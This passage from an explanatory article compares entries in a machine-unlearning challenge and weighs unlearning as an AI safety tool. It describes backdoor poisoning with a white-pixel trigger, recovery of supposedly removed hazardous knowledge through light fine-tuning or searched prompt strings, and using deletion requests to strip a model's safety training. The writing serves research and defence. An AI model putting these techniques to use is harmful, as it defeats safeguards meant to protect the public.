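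Cadet and colleagues tested seven of the entries and tuned each thoroughly, though they used only the transposed-weights method from the fifth-placed team. They used nine combinations of five image datasets and two kinds of network, the challenge's ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. The forget set was a random tenth of the training data. For each method and combination, they tried 300 settings, then applied the best to ten original models.

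They ranked the methods on two main measures. Retention deviation adds up the relative differences between a model's accuracy and a retrained model's on the retain, forget and test sets. Indiscernibility is highest when a simple membership inference attack does no better than guessing. On each measure, they sorted the methods into best, average and worst groups for every combination, then counted how often each method reached the best group.

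Kookmin's method came first on both retention deviation and indiscernibility. Plain fine-tuning, the challenge's baseline, tied with it on retention deviation and came third on indiscernibility. Fanchuan came fourth on retention deviation and fifth on indiscernibility. Tied methods share a rank, so six methods were ahead of it on retention deviation and nine on indiscernibility. The transposed-weights method, which is missing from the organisers' re-test, came third on retention deviation and tied for first on indiscernibility. It was also the fastest of the top methods, averaging about 11 times the speed of retraining on ResNet-18. This method and Kookmin's both held up against the strong attack that Hayes and colleagues had used.

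Kookmin's method did badly in one setting, CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, where its test accuracy was 38%, against 55% for retraining. This had little effect on its rank, because the ranking counts how often a method reaches the best group, not how far it falls short otherwise. Fanchuan's method matched retraining's 55%, but the simple attack was right 54% of the time against it, compared with 50% against Kookmin's.

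Kookmin's method would also have missed the challenge's time limit, about a fifth of retraining time, on three of the five datasets. Cadet and colleagues chose all the settings by comparing unlearned models with retrained ones. A developer who did the same for each deletion would have to retrain the model every time, which unlearning is meant to avoid.

Li and colleagues instead kept every method's original settings. They tested four of the entries and got much worse results. The last column of the table gives test accuracy after unlearning 1,000 random images from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

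| Method | Retention deviation: times in best group, out of 9 (Cadet and colleagues) | Indiscernibility: times in best group, out of 9 (Cadet and colleagues) | CIFAR-100 test accuracy, tuned (Cadet and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 test accuracy, untuned (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan (1st) | 6 | 5 | 55% | 92.3% |
| Kookmin (2nd) | 8 | 9 | 38% | 84.2% |
| Seif (3rd) | 7 | 7 | 43% | not tested |
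| Sebastian (4th) | 7 | 6 | 46% | not tested |
| Transposed weights (part of 5th) | 7 | 9 | 53% | 65.6% |
| Amnesiacs (6th) | 7 | 7 | 51% | not tested |
| Sun (7th) | 2 | 7 | 45% | 89.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 6 | 54% | not tested |
| Retraining | – | – | 55% | 92.9% |

The transposed-weights method lost 27 percentage points of test accuracy in this untuned test. It lost about six on the same dataset and type of network after Cadet and colleagues tuned it. Fanchuan kept its accuracy but hardly forgot anything. It classified 99.9% of the forget set correctly, compared with 90.1% for the retrained model and 100% for the original. With the same settings, however, it removed a whole class about as completely as retraining did. A method called PGU had the best balance on random images, with 92.8% test accuracy and a gap of 4.6 points on the forget set. It took 16% of retraining time, while each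 of the four entries took 4% or less.

No single entry wins across these tests. Kookmin's method and transposed weights look strongest after a long search for settings, and Sebastian's looks strongest without one, although the judgement about Sebastian's depends on one dataset. Researchers still treat the top entries as leading methods. *When unlearning is free*, from December 2025, runs its experiments on the first three. It uses other datasets because CASIA-SURF, the challenge's face dataset, is no longer free. Anyone comparing a newer method with the entries on the original task would need access to that dataset.

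## What do the results teach about unlearning as a safety tool?

The competition tested unlearning only as a way to delete personal data. AI safety researchers also hope to use it to remove hazardous knowledge from language models, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. Other proposed uses are undoing the effects of poisoned or mislabelled training data and removing unwanted behaviour. The results are direct evidence about deleting listed photographs from a small image classifier, and they apply to these other uses only by analogy. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) calls privacy deletion the most viable use of unlearning because it removes specific, identifiable data, whereas most safety uses are meant to control what a model can do.

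### How the safety uses differ from deleting photographs

The challenge organisers knew exactly which photographs to remove, could compare every entry with retrained models, and left none of a deleted person's photographs in the retain set.

Hazardous knowledge has none of these advantages. Retraining a modern language model from scratch takes too much computation, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), so researchers measure unlearning indirectly. It is also unclear what to remove. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), three of whom helped organise the challenge, accept that a developer can delete some plainly dangerous documents. But they point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to work out the formulas of toxic molecules, and few people would want a model that knows no chemistry. Barez and colleagues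 add that a model might rebuild a removed skill from what it still knows, for example by combining basic programming concepts into a cyberattack.

Poisoned data is closer to the competition's task, because it consists of particular training examples. However, a developer seldom finds all of them.

Unwanted behaviour is the furthest from the challenge's task of forgetting specific training examples. Language models often learn to give needlessly long answers, for instance, because the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer longer ones, and no short list of examples is responsible. Barez and colleagues argue that a model's values emerge from its knowledge and abilities as a whole, so removing selected knowledge cannot reliably change them. They are more hopeful about the narrower idea of removing what a model knows about its own situation, such as how its developers train it.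 Developers could then check whether it had been using that knowledge to misbehave.

| Use | Is there a retrained model to compare with? | Can the developer list the data? | Can the model rebuild what it lost? | What can an adversary do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting photographs (the challenge) | Yes | Yes | Hardly, since none of the person's photographs remain | Look for traces in the model's outputs |
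| Removing hazardous knowledge | Rarely, because of the cost | Only in part | Yes, from related harmless knowledge | Supply missing facts in a prompt, or retrain a downloaded model |
| Undoing poisoned or mislabelled data | Yes for small models, but undiscovered bad data affects it too | Usually only some of it | Yes, from the undiscovered bad data | Exploit the fault, or design poison that survives unlearning |
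| Removing unwanted behaviour | No clear equivalent | Rarely | Probably, if the cause remains | Look for prompts that bring the behaviour back |

### Is a retrained model the right target?

Seif Eddine Achour, who came third, objected to using retraining as the target, though it is a sensible one for privacy. In the slides by Triantafillou and colleagues, he wrote that the retrained model is "not always the ideal one" and that similarity to it is not a very good indicator of how well unlearning worked. He reported that another method of his had reduced accuracy by 24% on the forget set and only 1% on the retain set.

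In the competition, such a large fall could have lowered the score, because a model that does far worse than retrained models on the deleted photographs is easy to recognise. But if the aim is to stop a model from doing something, the developer wants a large fall. Achour's objection is therefore weak for privacy but much stronger for safety.

Retraining can also fail to stop the output that caused the complaint. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the training data includes people's own photographs from places like Disney World. Bogen and colleagues therefore separate removing the influence of training data, which is all the challenge measured, from suppressing certain outputs, which they think is often what people care about.

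Triantafillou and colleagues concede in the findings report that neither their definition nor their score suits every use of unlearning. They suggest that simpler measures may be enough for some problems, and they call for separate definitions for the different tasks now called unlearning.

### When the developer finds only some of the bad data

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) studies how to repair a model when its developer learns after training that someone tampered with the data, but can identify only a sample of the tampered examples. The rest stay in the retain set, so a model retrained on that set learns the same fault again. The paper calls the repair task "corrective unlearning". A method succeeds if the model gives correct answers where the tampering had caused wrong ones, whether or not it resembles a retrained model.

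They tried two kinds of tampering on CIFAR-10. For the first, they turned a few pixels white in the corner of 500 images, 1% of the training data, and gave those images the same label. A model trained on them learns a backdoor, which means it gives that label to any image with the white patch. For the second, they swapped the labels on half of the cats and half of the dogs. They then gave each unlearning method between 10% and 100% of the tampered images as its forget set.

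Retraining removed the backdoor only if the developer had found nearly all of the poisoned images. It brought no improvement when the developer had found less than 80%, so about a hundred undiscovered images were enough to keep the backdoor working. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the retain set, removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images. However, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about nine percentage points and did not help with the mislabelled cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues suspect that only a few weights link the white patch to the wrong answer, whereas many are involved in the confusion between cats and dogs. *Potion* (2024) describes a later method that reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

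Successfully removing the backdoor could have lowered a score like the challenge's, because a model without the backdoor is easy to distinguish from a retrained model that still has it.

The leading entries would probably struggle with this task. Five of the eight ignored the forget set, and their repair phases trained on the retain set, so the model would relearn the fault from any poison left there. Goel and colleagues did not test the entries, but they tested fine-tuning on the retain set, the idea behind the challenge's baseline. It failed to remove the backdoor for the same reason retraining did.

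A developer can also try to find the rest of the poisoned data. *Delta-Influence* (2024) starts from as little as one test example on which the model misbehaves and traces the misbehaviour back to the training examples responsible. This gives the developer a list of examples to remove, much as in the competition, and the developer then retrains the model without them.

Unlearning can fail even when a method is given every poisoned image. Li and colleagues gave each method all of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, and the results varied with the type and size of the attack. PGU, which had the best balance when they removed random images, lost accuracy when the number of wrongly labelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. L1 Sparse did best on wrong labels, although several entries had beaten it in the organisers' re-test. So a method's rank at deleting photographs is a poor guide to how well it will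 repair a poisoned model.

### Does removed knowledge come back?

Researchers often test language models for hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Experts chose questions related to weapons but harmless in themselves. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

In an experiment by Łucki and colleagues, unlearning reduced a model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. A very small amount of further training on examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as evidence that the unlearning was weak.

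In the competition, training on the retain set had the opposite role, because entrants used it to gradually erase what was left of the forget set. The effects probably differ because the language model still had the knowledge and unlearning had only hidden it. Barez and colleagues say that methods based on fine-tuning typically mask a capability and leave most of its underlying structure intact. If so, a developer who copied the winners by damaging a model and then repairing it might restore hazardous knowledge during the repair. This is speculation, since the challenge involved no language models.

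Feng and colleagues also show that such tests can exaggerate what a model remembers. They trained a small language model, Phi-1.5, on some of the questions in a multiple-choice version of TOFU, a popular unlearning benchmark about invented authors. Its accuracy then rose on questions about other invented authors. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU existed, so it could not have known about them, and the questions must share patterns that help with guessing. When training on the retain set improves a model's answers about the forget set, the model may therefore have learned such patterns without recovering any memories.

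Prompts can cause the same problem. Some tests use a computer search to find a string of text that makes an unlearned model answer correctly. Feng and colleagues calculate that a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) can carry about 1,500 bits of information. Storing enough answers to score 55% on the biology questions would take about 1,430 bits, so the string itself could in principle contain the answers.

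To test this, they trained a copy of a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them. They then searched for a string that worked on this copy and gave it to the ordinary model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string can add knowledge to the model. But it may also have helped the model pick the right letter in a multiple-choice test, and this experiment does not separate the two effects.

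The answer format affects the results. With a string of this kind, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it chose a letter and 26.3% when it had to write out the answer. In another test, which searched for the shortest text that would produce each correct answer, the format changed which of two unlearning methods looked better. When the models wrote out their answers, one of the methods seemed to make hazardous knowledge easier to extract than before unlearning. Feng and colleagues conclude that these tests cannot settle whether unlearning works. They recommend that researchers limit and report how much information a test adds, and test models in the formats people will use.

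*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) has an example that is hard to interpret for another reason. Unlearning appeared to work, lowering the probability that a model gave to the correct answers from 0.98 to 0.06. But when a user asked which language one invented author writes in, the model's reply still contained the word "English". The paper treats this as a leak, but a model that had never read about the author might well say the same, because English is the obvious guess.

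The competition's method of comparing unlearned models with retrained ones could resolve many of these doubts. A researcher could give the same further training or prompts to both the unlearned model and a model that never saw the forget set. If both improve equally fast, they are learning the answers from the test. If the unlearned model improves much faster, it had kept some of the knowledge.

This is possible when the knowledge comes from a short final round of training that researchers can repeat. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, did so with models that answer questions about images. They added multiple-choice questions in a final round of training and trained comparison models without the forget set. The unlearned models kept part of the knowledge they seemed to have lost. When the researchers reordered the answer options,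 these models answered 25% of the forgotten science questions correctly, against 6% for the comparison models.

Khan and colleagues also examined the internal activity of 170 unlearned models that still performed well on the retain set. Unlearning brought 78% of them closer to the comparison model in their accuracy scores but moved 94% of them further from it in their internal activity. This greater distance does not prove that knowledge remains, because any change to the weights can cause it, but it does mean that similar outputs are poor evidence of similar models. The challenge judged its entries by their outputs alone.

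### Keeping the knowledge out from the start

A developer can also remove hazardous documents before training, which produces the equivalent of the competition's retrained model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They searched the training data for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. In the stricter version they discarded all of these, about 8% of all documents. In the milder version they used a small language model to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

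The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, even after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. They were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models with the best safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues added after training. The result is also relevant to Feng and colleagues' doubts. If further training mainly taught models the material afresh, the filtered models should have caught up about as quickly as the others. They didn't, which suggests that the other models had kept much of the knowledge, although the filtered models may also have learned more slowly because they had read less biology overall.

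Filtering has gaps too, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues reduced this problem with circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. But no combination of defenses they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied information in the prompt. Filtering also requires the developer to decide what is dangerous before training starts. Unlearning could be most useful when a danger becomes clear later, because the developer must then either train a new model or change the existing one.

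### One safeguard among several

Unlearning is more promising for models that a company keeps on its own servers. Outsiders cannot retrain such a model unless the company sells that as a service, and the company can monitor requests and block dangerous answers. If someone gets past those defences, they can extract less hazardous knowledge from a model that has unlearned some of it. Bogen and colleagues likewise see unlearning as one tool among many, and they think reasonable but imperfect efforts may be enough in some legal settings.

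It is less clear how much companies rely on unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues quote 2025 statements in which Anthropic and OpenAI announced precautions for new models because of biological and chemical risks, but the quoted passages do not mention unlearning.

The case against depending on unlearning is strong. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others, and can even reinforce harmful content in them. Barez and colleagues warn that each round of removal tends to damage a model a little, and that this damage accumulates. They also note that a model without detailed knowledge of security flaws may fail to recognise and avoid them. A more recent survey, *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), finds that selective forgetting is possible but calls current methods immature. Unlearning is even less dependable for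 downloadable models, because anyone can retrain them and the developer cannot recall the copies.

Unlearning could even make a model more dangerous. Triantafillou and colleagues warn in the findings report that if a language model learned from a set of examples to avoid toxic output, someone could in theory make it unlearn those examples. The competition did not test this. The added risk is probably modest for downloadable models, since O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning can already undo existing protections. A company that lets customers request deletions has more reason to worry, because it would need to check that nobody was using those requests to remove the model's safety training.
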